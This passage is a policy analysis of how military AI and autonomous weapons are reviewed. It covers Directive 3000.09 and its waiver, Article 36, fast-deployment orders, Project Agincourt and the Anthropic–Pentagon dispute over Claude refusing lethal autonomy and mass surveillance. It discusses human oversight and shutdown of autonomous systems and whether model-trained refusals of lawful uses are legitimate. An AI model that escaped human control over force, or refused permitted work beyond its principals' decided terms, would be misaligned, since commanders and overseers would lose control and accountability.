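Before development, the sponsor must also show that the weapon will finish an attack within the time and area its commander intends, and that if it can't, it will stop or get an operator's input before continuing. The weapon's design and the plan for its use must account for risks to anyone or anything that isn't a target. In both rounds, weapons that use AI must be consistent with the department's ethical principles, one of which requires that people be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

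The first round of review comes later than its name suggests, because formal development of a major programme begins only at "Milestone B", a decision point in American weapons buying. For other programmes it begins after a preliminary design review, once engineers have reduced the main technical risks. By then they may well have built prototypes and trained a version of the targeting model. The directive therefore does not require senior approval before the training run itself, which matters if the danger is that someone will steal the model. It is stricter about fielding, because the second round applies however the department bought the weapon, so a service can't avoid review by calling its drones prototypes.

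The directive's criteria contain no numbers. A sponsor has to minimise the probability and consequences of failure, and under the directive, this means reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". The directive makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, but doesn't set any. Two sets of officials could apply the same text to the same test results and reach opposite decisions without either misreading it.

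An approved weapon also needs new reviews if its algorithms, missions, operating environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those that officials approved, enough to take it outside the earlier approval. A drone validated in temperate Europe would probably need new reviews before being used in the tropics. Lesser changes require only further testing. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) gives machine learning as an example of something that could change a weapon's operating state and so require this testing. A working group can advise on whether a particular weapon needs senior approval, but only when someone asks. A team that retrains its model every few weeks could therefore end up with a version very different from the approved one without making any single change that looks substantial. Comparing each new version with the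 approved one, rather than the previous one, would reveal this.

### The urgent-need waiver

In cases of "urgent military need", any of the four officials who take part in the reviews can ask the deputy secretary of defense for a waiver. A waiver removes the two rounds of approval and the list of things that officials must verify. The waiver provision does not mention the directive's separate requirements for legal reviews and rigorous testing, so a weapon fielded under a waiver should still have a lawyer's opinion and a test record. However, senior officials may not have checked whether the tests were good enough.

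The directive does not define urgent need, limit how long a waiver lasts or require the weapon to be reviewed afterwards. Congress has addressed some of these gaps with a reporting requirement. According to AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, the defence secretary must now notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of issuing a waiver. The notice must give the reason, describe the weapon and state how long the waiver should last. Congressional Research Service analysts identify section 1061 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 as the source of this requirement.

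A weapon could be in combat within the thirty days, before any legislator hears of it. Notification gives the committees no veto, so their main remedies would be hearings and control of funding. This seems reasonable in a real emergency, since a state under attack can't wait for a committee to meet, but it is a poor arrangement if officials come to treat the whole of a long rivalry with another power as "urgent". A state that copied the American waiver would do well to add an expiry date, after which the weapon must pass the ordinary review or leave service.

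### Appropriate levels of human judgment

Directive 3000.09 requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service explains that this refers to broader decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and doesn't require manual control of it. People often misread the phrase as requiring someone to approve each shot. Suppose a commander knows which radars operate in a valley, checks that none of them is civilian, and sends a radar-hunting drone there for an hour. She has exercised judgement over the use of force, even though the drone picks the radar.

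A 2018 US government paper explained that the wording is flexible because no single level of judgement suits every weapon and situation. The right level can even differ between functions of the same weapon. This argument has merit, because an operator with two seconds and a blurred image can approve a strike without judging anything. A rule that counted approvals would rate that operator above a commander who thought hard about an attack but did not approve each strike.

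The standard has no stated minimum. According to Just Security, American diplomats said in 2016 that the wording was deliberately vague. If a commander sent drones to search a whole province for a week and attack anything that looked like an army lorry, reviewers would presumably object, and could cite the requirement to limit attacks in time and area. But the directive doesn't specify whether the limit is a week, a day or an hour, so different reviewers under more pressure could accept a week.

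Officials have also described the rule as stricter than it is. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Defense Department official claimed that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". That phrase usually means that a person chooses or approves each target, but the directive provides a route for approving weapons that work without such a person. The official may have been describing current practice accurately, but the department could change that practice without amending its policy.

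### Article 36 reviews and two European procedures

Many states are legally required to review new weapons under Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. When a party to the protocol studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare, it must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has never ratified the protocol, but it reviews weapons under its own policy. Directive 3000.09 requires a legal review when a service buys or modifies an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon.

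A reviewing lawyer asks whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether soldiers can direct it at military targets and limit its effects. For older weapons, such as poisoned bullets, the lawyer can answer much of this from the design. But judging whether a targeting model can tell a tank from a tractor requires test results, so the legal opinion can only be as reliable as the tests. A weapon may also be lawful only under certain conditions. A drone that hunts ships could be lawful in open sea but unlawful in a strait full of fishing boats, and a useful review would record that restriction for the commanders who will use the drone.

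Article 36 leaves the method of review to each state. It does not require states to publish the results, and no outside body checks them. Few governments have publicly described a standing procedure. The required review also covers only legality, so a weapon can pass even if it is easy to steal, likely to break down, or certain to alarm a neighbour into building its own.

In Britain, military lawyers carry out the Article 36 review, and separate policies deal with AI. In 2022 the Ministry of Defence declared weapons unacceptable if they identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". This rules out a category of weapon, which the Pentagon's directive does not do. The difference may be small in practice, because "context-appropriate" is about as open to interpretation as the Pentagon's "appropriate". The British rules differ more in scope. JSP 936, the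 ministry's November 2024 directive on dependable AI in defence, covers AI throughout the armed forces, whether or not it is part of a weapon. Each defence organisation must have a senior officer responsible for its AI, and riskier projects need approval at a higher level.

Sweden gives the legal question to its delegation for reviewing weapons projects, a committee that dates from 1974 and combines lawyers with experts in medicine, weapons technology and military affairs. If a project does not meet the legal requirements, the delegation can press the armed forces to redesign the weapon, restrict its use or look for an alternative. A mixed committee suits AI rather well if someone on it understands machine learning, because a lawyer working alone may not know which questions to ask about a test report.

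The American procedure is the most detailed of the three, but it covers only a narrow class of weapons. The British rules cover far more systems, with fewer requirements for each. A state writing its own rules could apply something like JSP 936 to all military AI and something like the American checklist to weapons that choose their own targets.

### The case for judging each weapon

Michael Horowitz, whom the Pentagon put in charge of updating Directive 3000.09 in 2022, told NOTUS that his team had drafted it to adapt to new technologies. In the same report, Republican senator Mike Rounds predicted that any policy in this field will be out of date within six months. A rule based on whether a weapon works against a capable enemy can outlast several generations of software, while one that named particular algorithms or sensors would date quickly.

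Paul Scharre, who led the working group that drafted the original directive in 2012, has long argued that states should start from the role they want people to play in war rather than from the machines. If that is right, the degree of autonomy is a poor guide to danger. An automatic gun that shoots down mortar shells is highly autonomous but fairly safe, while a semi-autonomous missile can kill a wedding party if its operator selects the wrong target. Officials who consider the weapon, operator and mission together can treat the two differently, whereas a rule based on autonomy alone would restrict the gun and allow the missile.

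There is also a humanitarian argument for case-by-case review. According to a March 2018 US paper cited by the Congressional Research Service, automated targeting can let weapons strike military objectives more accurately and with less risk to civilians. A prohibition would give up that benefit before anyone had measured it, whereas case-by-case review lets a sponsor try to prove it.

Horowitz is not very worried about the coming update because he trusts the military to give high priority to the reliability of the weapons it deploys. Soldiers have an obvious interest in reliability, since an unreliable weapon may hit their own side or miss the enemy, but they have a weaker interest in preventing other kinds of error. A drone that destroys every tank it finds, along with some of the cars parked nearby, might look very reliable to the brigade that depends on it. The directive's requirement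 to account for risks to non-targets exists for this reason, but it works only if reviewers enforce it even when the people asking for the weapon have no complaints.

Urgency can weaken the incentive further. In his counter-drone memo, Hegseth tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system, which is fair because delay can also kill people. The memo also stops services from repeating a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates new risk, as ExecutiveGov reports. This saves months of duplicate work, but a new climate or enemy tactic may not look material until the weapon has failed. Good judgement also requires staff, and the office that oversees responsible military AI had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's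 ambitions* (2026).

### Discretion and secrecy

Human Rights Watch judged the 2023 directive inadequate. It wants "meaningful human control" over each use of force and considers "appropriate" judgement too weak a substitute. It objects partly because the officials who decide what counts as appropriate belong to the department that wants the weapon, and one of their colleagues can waive the review. The directive also binds only the Defense Department, so an armed CIA drone would need no approval under it. Because the directive is a policy, a defence secretary can rewrite it, and NSPM-11 has ordered a rewrite on a 90-day timetable.

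Defenders of review can answer some of these criticisms. A vague standard that testers apply rigorously may restrain a weapon more than a precise one that nobody checks. "Meaningful" is also no easier to define than "appropriate". Congress could extend the directive to other agencies and put its main provisions into law while keeping case-by-case review. Horowitz himself would welcome legislation that puts a person at the centre of decisions to use force.

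The objection that these reviews are secret is harder to answer. Senior officials have not publicly confirmed whether the United States has developed, or is developing, lethal autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service. Just Security found neither a report of an offensive, fully autonomous American weapon in service nor an official statement ruling one out. Outsiders therefore can't tell how often the senior reviewers refuse a weapon or send one back with conditions, and without that record they can't check the claim that officials can be trusted to judge each case.

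Governments have good reasons to hide what a weapon can do, but those reasons hardly apply to annual figures for the number of weapons that sponsors submitted and the number that officials approved, refused, sent back or waived. A legislature could use these figures to see whether the review ever stops anything, and an enemy would learn almost nothing from them.

### Software that recommends targets

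Directive 3000.09 applies to weapons, so it largely leaves out decision-support software. Scale AI, an American contractor, uses the term "agentic warfare" for the use of AI agents that plan, test and carry out multi-step actions and offer commanders courses of action. Just Security says it is unclear where such agents fit in the Pentagon's categories.

Military AI systems are already in heavy use. According to NOTUS, Anthropic's model Claude helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the American campaign against Iran, an average of one every 86 seconds. Many people would have shared the work, so the average doesn't show how long anyone spent on each target, but it suggests that the approval process may have left little time to reconsider a strike.

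Early in the same war, an American strike hit a school in the Iranian city of Minab, killing an estimated 120 children. The school had reportedly been labelled a military facility because of outdated data. Neither NOTUS nor Bloomberg establishes that an AI system chose the school. The case still shows that a review of weapons can't catch errors in the information used to select a target, since the missile may have passed every test and flown exactly where it was sent.

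The Pentagon's revised targeting doctrine makes the gap more pressing. In it, the Pentagon foresees a move from systems in which a person starts each action to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", as quoted by Bloomberg. The doctrine also calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines on AI-enhanced decisions but doesn't supply them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself and that commanders remain in charge of every decision.

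One way to close the gap is to review targeting software as if it were part of the weapon. Testers would measure how often it proposes the wrong object and how often operators notice, since a program with a 5 percent error rate is much less dangerous if its users catch most of the errors. They would also check how old the data is. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 is a small step towards this. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the act requires a standard framework for assessing the AI models that the department uses. Depending on how officials write it, the framework could cover whether a model helps people choose targets well, or only whether it is secure and performs as advertised.

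### What Congress has enacted and proposed

So far Congress has mostly required the Pentagon to report. The authorisation act for fiscal year 2024 requires the defence secretary to notify the defence committees within 30 days of any change to Directive 3000.09 and explain the change, so the committees should learn of the NSPM-11 update even if the public doesn't. The following year's act requires annual reports through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The 2026 act added the notices of waivers and, according to AGORA, brought legal reviews into the annual report. None of these provisions sets a standard that a weapon must meet.

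Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, explains that the Senate's bill for fiscal year 2027 would write the existing review into law and elaborate on what human judgement requires. Weapons would need to allow human supervision, give operators a way to intervene or end an attack, include a fail-safe that restores manual control, and keep records of the data and logic behind their choice of targets. The Pentagon would have to keep a repository of failures and near misses. The bill would also prohibit using AI to decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

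NOTUS objects that the bill doesn't spell out what human judgement would look like. This is true for the operator, since the bill lists features that the machine must have but not what an operator must know or consider before using it. The main military attraction of these weapons is that they can operate where an enemy has jammed communications, and an operator can't intervene in an attack by a drone that has lost its link. The Senate's text could therefore restrict the weapons that armed forces most want, depending on its final wording and how officials read it, although the same bill urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology.

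The House version would require the Pentagon to update the directive with many of the same issues in mind, but it leaves more of the detail to the department. The House passed its bill by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). An attempt to begin debate in the Senate had failed eight days earlier, and staff of the two armed services committees then began negotiating a compromise.

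Congress had not reached a compromise by 3 December, so the provisions on autonomous weapons were still proposals. That day, Senate majority leader John Thune took a first procedural step towards a package that could combine the defence bill with money to keep the government open after 11 December. Richman (2026) reports that Thune hoped to publish a text that weekend, and that senators were still arguing over whether to cut off funds for the war in Iran (*Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA*). Both bills expire if Congress does not finish by 3 January 2027. Democrats take control of both chambers that day, and Jack Reed, who helped write the language the Senate committee adopted, is in line to chair that committee. That language would have a good chance of returning, though it would still need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

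### The ship, the swarm and the model under review

Under the American procedure, the warship's defensive system would probably be exempt from senior review because an operator supervises it, it protects a crewed platform against sudden attack, and it fires at missiles and drones. The navy must still test it, complete a legal review and record why the exemption applies. The exemption covers only use against materiel, so using the automatic mode against crewed speedboats would at least require legal advice. Under the directive, the operator of a supervised weapon should also be able to stop it before it does unacceptable damage. An operator may not manage this if a friendly aircraft appears on the screen only two seconds before the system fires. The navy can test this in an exercise with a tired crew and many aircraft nearby.

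The swarm needs both rounds of approval because it chooses among tanks, the tanks have people in them, and it isn't being used for local defence. Its sponsor might argue that it is exempt because an operator selected the formation as a specific target group. That argument holds while the tanks stay together. Once they scatter, the drones are searching for individual vehicles, which could include a tank from another unit or a captured one that friendly troops are driving. Reviewers could reasonably approve the swarm on the condition that, if the formation has dispersed, it requests instructions or breaks off, and it would have to break off when the enemy is jamming its communications. If the army finds this too restrictive, it should request approval to hunt individual tanks and present test results that justify it.

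Directive 3000.09 does not apply to the model with cyber abilities while a company is training it. The company is not part of the Defense Department, a model for office work is not a weapon, and the directive explicitly excludes autonomous cyber capabilities. If the air force later put the model into a drone that picks its own targets, reviewers would examine it as one component of the drone, long after the decision to train it. A state bound by Article 36 that adopted the model for attacking networks would have to consider whether that use was lawful, at least where the effects resembled those of a weapon. Britain's policy would apply once its armed forces began to develop or adopt the model. None of these procedures gives officials a say in whether the company releases the model.

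## Fast deployment for any lawful use

The Pentagon's current leaders regard the time lost to reviews as the greater danger. They want units to get a system quickly if its use is lawful, and they want anyone who would hold it back to have to justify the delay.

### The case for speed

Rivals won't wait for a cautious state to finish its tests. The White House claims in NSPM-11, the presidential memorandum of June 2026, that competitors already use autonomous technology with little regard for human oversight. If that is right, a government that holds back its own systems leaves its soldiers to face autonomous weapons without anything comparable, and does not keep those weapons out of war.

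Delay also harms people, although its victims are harder to count than those of a faulty weapon. Suppose an enemy sends ten drones a month at a base, and a new jammer would stop six of them. Another year of testing might improve the jammer, but 72 drones that it could have stopped would get through in the meantime. An official can expect an inquiry after approving a faulty jammer, but probably not after refusing a useful one for a year. Making refusals as visible as approvals would reduce this bias toward delay.

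Fast deployment still has legal limits. Soldiers must distinguish civilians from combatants and avoid attacks that would cause excessive civilian harm, and intelligence agencies must obey limits on domestic surveillance. Supporters of fast deployment can fairly ask why an extra precaution from an official or a software company should count for more than rules made by treaty negotiators and legislatures.

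This argument is much stronger for some systems than for others. A jammer that fails leaves the base about as exposed as before, provided that it doesn't disrupt friendly aircraft, but a swarm that mistakes buses for tanks causes harm that wouldn't otherwise have happened. The appeal to law also presupposes testing, just as a legal review does. Officials can easily defend speeding up deployment by cutting queues and duplicate paperwork, but they would struggle to defend cutting the measurements that the legal judgement depends on.

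### Hegseth's January strategy

The Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Department of Defense, adopted this position in an AI strategy that Hegseth issued on 9 January. He wrote that "speed wins" and that moving too slowly is more dangerous than "imperfect alignment", meaning that a model's behaviour doesn't fully match what people intend. He gave no estimate of either risk, and the comparison is unlikely to hold for every system, from a document summariser to a drone swarm.

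Several of Hegseth's orders replace open-ended review with a deadline. The department's AI office must arrange with suppliers to deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release, and buyers must treat this as a primary criterion. Anyone who refuses that office's request for data must justify the refusal within seven days. A Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly can waive any requirement not set by statute. Directive 3000.09 is policy, not statute, so on a literal reading the board could waive the senior reviews it requires, although Hegseth doesn't mention the directive and it has its own waiver procedure. The under secretary for research and engineering, who sets up the board, is also one of the three officials who must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development.

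The strategy still requires systems to comply with the law and the AI office to set benchmarks for whether models answer truthfully and without ideological "tuning". Every contract for AI services had to include "any lawful use" language within 180 days, by early July. Hegseth wanted models free from suppliers' policies that might limit lawful military applications. He did not set a maximum error rate for targeting models. He told officials to eliminate "blockers" affecting test and evaluation, but the wording leaves unclear whether he wanted faster testing or less of it.

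Seven projects are meant to set the pace. Swarm Forge pairs elite combat units with technology companies to find and expand new ways of fighting with AI. Agent Network develops AI agents for battle management, from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes. GenAI.mil gives three million military and civilian staff access to commercial models. Each project has a single accountable leader and had six months to produce a first demonstration.

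Hegseth's choice of measurements is less reassuring. Project leaders report monthly on how quickly they deploy, and future funding depends mainly on how much people use a system and on its "mission impact". People may use a tool because it is convenient, even if its output is wrong. Software that quickly suggests plausible but wrong targets could be deployed fast and used widely, so it matters a great deal whether officials count wrong targets when they measure impact.

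### NSPM-11 and the suppliers

NSPM-11 extended the policy to the intelligence agencies and other bodies with a national security role. The White House gave agencies 120 days to revise their purchasing so that staff could get advanced models from several vendors as quickly as the public does. The memo still requires checks of security and function, and calls for systems that people can monitor and correct. Defence and intelligence chiefs had the same 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI, so agencies had to speed up their buying before a common standard could have come into use.

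The provisions on suppliers are stricter. Agencies must ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can block, disable or degrade a system that forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. This is reasonable because nobody should have to fight with a weapon that its manufacturer can switch off.

Agencies must also end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies, including subcontractors, that repeatedly act against the memo's policies. Agency heads can grant exceptions for up to a year, for instance for urgent operations or testing, and must report each one to two presidential advisers within 30 days. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* reads this as a rule against companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their technology. The government, like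 any customer, may leave a supplier whose terms it dislikes, but under this rule a company that refused one military use could also lose unrelated intelligence work. That would leave agencies dependent on fewer vendors, which the White House says it wants to avoid.

NSPM-11 forbids unlawful surveillance and requires respect for civil liberties. The privacy group EPIC dismissed such assurances as "lip service" in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). A ban on unlawful surveillance adds little by itself, because such surveillance was already illegal. The harder question is what agencies may do with AI in areas the law doesn't address.

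### Delay as an operational risk

The counter-drone memo of 28 September applies the same approach to the narrower problem of defending bases, critical infrastructure and other sites in the United States. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*, reports that officials must treat any delay in handling a request as an operational risk. Hegseth ordered a review of how the department obtains radio frequencies for counter-drone equipment. He also wants a single process for approving software on military networks, which would cut approval times from months to days or weeks for systems that have already passed their tests.

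That last condition makes the memo a better model than the January strategy. Moving a tested jammer through a queue faster loses little evidence. The memo also creates a shared store of hazard assessments, so each base doesn't have to repeat the same work.

An official who refuses a request must sign an explanation, so an overworked one may approve a doubtful request because that takes less effort. Requiring a short signed reason for approvals too would remove this imbalance. Interim approvals can become permanent if nobody reviews them, so, like urgent-need waivers, they should have an end date. Each should also name the test that officials must finish by then.

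### The revised targeting doctrine

Fast approval matters more as software takes over more of the decision to strike. In April 2026, the Pentagon added a chapter on the future to its joint targeting doctrine, which sets out how American forces decide what to fire at. According to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, the doctrine says that faster warfare and adversaries' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", and that AI is expected to shorten the time between detecting a target and striking it.

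They also expect it to make targeting more accurate by comparing data from several sources. Some targeting experts share that hope and suggest that software could check proposed targets against public maps and flag anything odd for a person to examine. Such a check might have flagged the school in Minab, where outdated data reportedly led to the strike. Targeting can be both fast and careful if some of the time AI saves goes into checking.

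The doctrine doesn't guarantee that it will. The text warns against relying too heavily on AI without human oversight, and holds commanders responsible for priorities, effects and timing whatever tools they use. But if the tempo rises, the same commander will answer for more strikes after spending less time on each. Outsiders can't follow how the guidance changes, because the latest public version dates from 2018.

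The doctrine shows planners what kind of war to prepare for, although it does not authorise a weapon. The Pentagon has since begun to build an organisation for such a war.

### Project Agincourt

Hegseth announced Project Agincourt on 30 September 2026 to create the Autonomous Warfare Command. Owen West, a former marine and energy trader, runs the project and reports directly to Hegseth.

The timetable is short. In Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, a memo of 30 November gives these dates:

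- 4 December 2026: send implementation guidance to the forces, and direct the services on career fields for robotics;
- 31 December 2026: confer with Congress about the command's proposed powers over acquisition and other matters;
- 7 January 2027: nominate a commander;
- 1 October 2027: reach initial operational capability.

West and his deputy wrote that if Congress doesn't legislate, the defence secretary can delegate powers he already has. The command may therefore start operating before lawmakers who want to attach conditions to it have agreed on any.

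The milestones Vincent reports concern staff, organisation and legal powers, not test results. The command has a fixed opening date, and some $54 billion has been requested for the Pentagon's existing autonomous warfare group, so officials will find it awkward to tell their superiors that a system isn't ready. The command therefore needs testers whose careers don't depend on meeting the date.

### Two uses that Anthropic refused

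The most serious resistance to the policy came from a supplier, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The company had worked with American defence and intelligence agencies since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon granted Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military work allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

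When the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil in autumn 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

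On 24 February 2026, Hegseth gave Amodei until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. He said that if Amodei did not, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. The threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that the company endangers national security and the second that it is essential to it. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

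On the 27th President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, allowing six months for departments that relied on it. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. On 3 March he issued formal designations under two statutes, and the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days. Negotiations continued, and on 4 March Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, emailed Amodei about draft contract language and said they were "very close here".

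### Two courts and two statutes

Anthropic challenged the designations separately because different courts hear cases under the two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures, and in July she heard argument on a permanent ruling in a hearing that Lawfare covered live. But The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) reported that the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused in April to suspend the other designation while it considered the case.

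| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they may do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage it, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful by two votes to one, 25 September 2026 |

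Judge Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it, and had denied the company a fair process beforehand. The government had warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation, but unrebutted evidence showed that once the Pentagon had deployed a model, the company could not see its prompts, change it or shut it down. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model and argued instead that it did not trust the company. Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose another vendor, but not that it could bar its contractors from all business with Anthropic.

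In the D.C. Circuit's majority, however, Judge Gregory Katsas read "manipulate" in its plain sense, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. Anthropic trains Claude not to perform certain tasks, which affects how the product works, and the company's motive doesn't matter under this statute. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's "noble intentions". They also rejected its retaliation claim, because the Pentagon had kept doing business with the company through years of public advocacy and broke with it only over the contract.

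Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought "manipulate" should share the hostile or deceptive sense of the words around it, since otherwise the government could designate any contractor that enforced lawful restrictions in good faith. The National Law Review adds that the majority's reading might cover an ordinary software provider merely because it can cut off a customer who doesn't pay. That would give officials a penalty they could use in almost any contract dispute.

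For now, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude and can forbid contractors to use it in defence work, but the September ruling doesn't bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding* reports the company's argument that the panel had turned a law aimed at hostile foreigners into one that could reach every government contractor. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had apparently not decided by 3 December.

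### Whether a supplier may set the threshold

The courts' rulings on the government's measures leave open who should decide the limits on military AI. The government's best argument is that voters can remove a president but not a chief executive, and that an army buying from five companies might have to obey five different sets of limits. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which supported the government in court, accepts in an institute statement that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he says it can't expect to become embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations".

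In a disputed account of a December 2025 meeting, Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders told him the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to a red line. No government could sensibly accept that requirement during an attack. Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic sought any say in operations beyond its usage policy. Amodei maintained that the company's exceptions concerned "high-level usage areas, and not operational decision-making", as quoted in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*.

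Anthropic's reliability argument is more a factual claim about what its models can safely do than a claim to authority over the military, much as a crane manufacturer can state a load limit without taking over the building site. The company had trained and tested Claude, and it told the Pentagon that its proposals came from knowing how the models fail. The Pentagon could have answered with its own test results. NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports that government lawyers instead argued that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the department can't evaluate them as it would hardware. If that is true, the department has a problem with fast deployment generally, because testers who can't find a restriction hidden in a model can't be confident of finding a tendency to misidentify vehicles either.

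The 30-day rule for new models makes the department more dependent on its suppliers' choices and gives it less time to check them. A deployed version of Claude is static, which supports Anthropic's claim that it could not interfere with a mission. But each replacement is a newly trained model, and the supplier could have changed something in it, deliberately or not.

The company argues that surveillance law hasn't kept up with AI. An agency might lawfully hold travel records, purchase histories and social media posts about millions of people. Analysts could never read them all, so in practice most people kept some privacy. A model could combine the records into a profile of each person without anyone breaking a rule written for human analysts. A promise to stay within the law offers little protection against uses the law hasn't yet addressed. The ACLU and CDT (2026), two civil liberties groups,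 asked the D.C. Circuit to consider how much data the Pentagon and other agencies collect and the dangers of applying AI to it.

These two arguments support different remedies. Testers can investigate whether Claude is reliable enough for a weapon, and Anthropic's objection should lapse if a later model passes demanding tests. A legislature should decide how far a state may watch its own citizens. A company can refuse to take part, but it has no better claim than anyone else to decide for the whole country.

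A supplier's threshold is also weak protection. Anthropic's was only contractual, and the company couldn't see whether the Pentagon was complying. Hegseth told Amodei that the department had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon as the talks with Anthropic collapsed. The deal reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei, a competitor, called "safety theater" in an internal memo. In May, Google and OpenAI were among the companies that signed agreements for classified networks. By then Hegseth had ordered "any lawful use" language into every AI contract. If officials followed the order, those contracts let the Pentagon use the models in autonomous weapons and surveillance wherever the law allows. Technical safeguards might remain, but under the D.C. Circuit's reading, training a model to refuse such work could count as manipulation.

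A supplier may reasonably decline to sell for a use it considers unsafe, and both Thayer and Judge Lin's ruling leave room for that. But it shouldn't be able to change its terms during an operation. A government that dislikes private thresholds would do better to publish its own conditions for the same uses, and show that its systems meet them, than to blacklist the supplier. Suppliers are often the first to know where their models fail, and they may stop warning a government that punishes them for objecting.

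### A ship, a swarm and a model at speed

The warship's defensive system is the best candidate for fast deployment because a delay leaves the crew exposed and the targets are missiles and drones. If the navy has tested the automatic mode on one ship, it can install the same version on sister ships without repeating every safety review, as long as their radars and other equipment match. An interim approval could restrict the mode to waters with little civilian air traffic until the navy has finished testing it in crowded airspace. Once the navy has bought the system, the manufacturer should have no say in when the captain switches it on.

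The swarm is the use that Anthropic refused, and "any lawful use" would permit it whenever an attack complied with the law of war. Whether an attack by this swarm complies depends on how well the drones can distinguish tanks from other vehicles after the formation scatters. If a supplier says that its model can't do this reliably, the army should test the claim before issuing the swarm to brigades, even if the army's programme misses a deadline. The case for speed would support early trials on a range, and perhaps fielding the swarm in a mode that requires a person to approve each target, but it doesn't support skipping this test.

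Anthropic's Mythos is a close real example of the model with cyber abilities. The company briefed officials on it before making it available outside the company in April 2026, and the National Security Agency reportedly began using it while the Pentagon still called Anthropic a supply chain risk. Early access is valuable for defence because officials can find and repair flaws in their own networks before an attacker uses a similar model. Using it against an adversary, which Anthropic's military terms already allowed, is a separate decision. None of the speed policies includes a test for whether a company should train or release such a model. Their deadline for adopting it starts only when the public, including hostile states and criminals, can already use it.

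## Prohibitions that no official may waive

In every process described so far, someone can give approval. The deputy defence secretary can waive senior review of an autonomous weapon, and the Pentagon's Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement not set by statute. Supporters of prohibition argue that officials should not have this discretion over certain systems, which should never enter service however important the objective or good the test results.

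Part of the case for prohibitions that no official can waive is that governments ask for exceptions when they are frightened or losing, which is when they judge risk least reliably. A rule with an emergency exception therefore tends to be waived in the situation its drafters meant it to cover. A rival can also trust a flat ban more easily than a promise to weigh each case carefully. But a flat ban will sometimes keep out a weapon that would have done more good than harm, so its drafters have to make it narrow enough that this rarely happens.

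### Two bans and a set of limits

The best-known proposal comes from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war. It wants states to ban two kinds of autonomous weapon and restrict all the others (ICRC, 2026).

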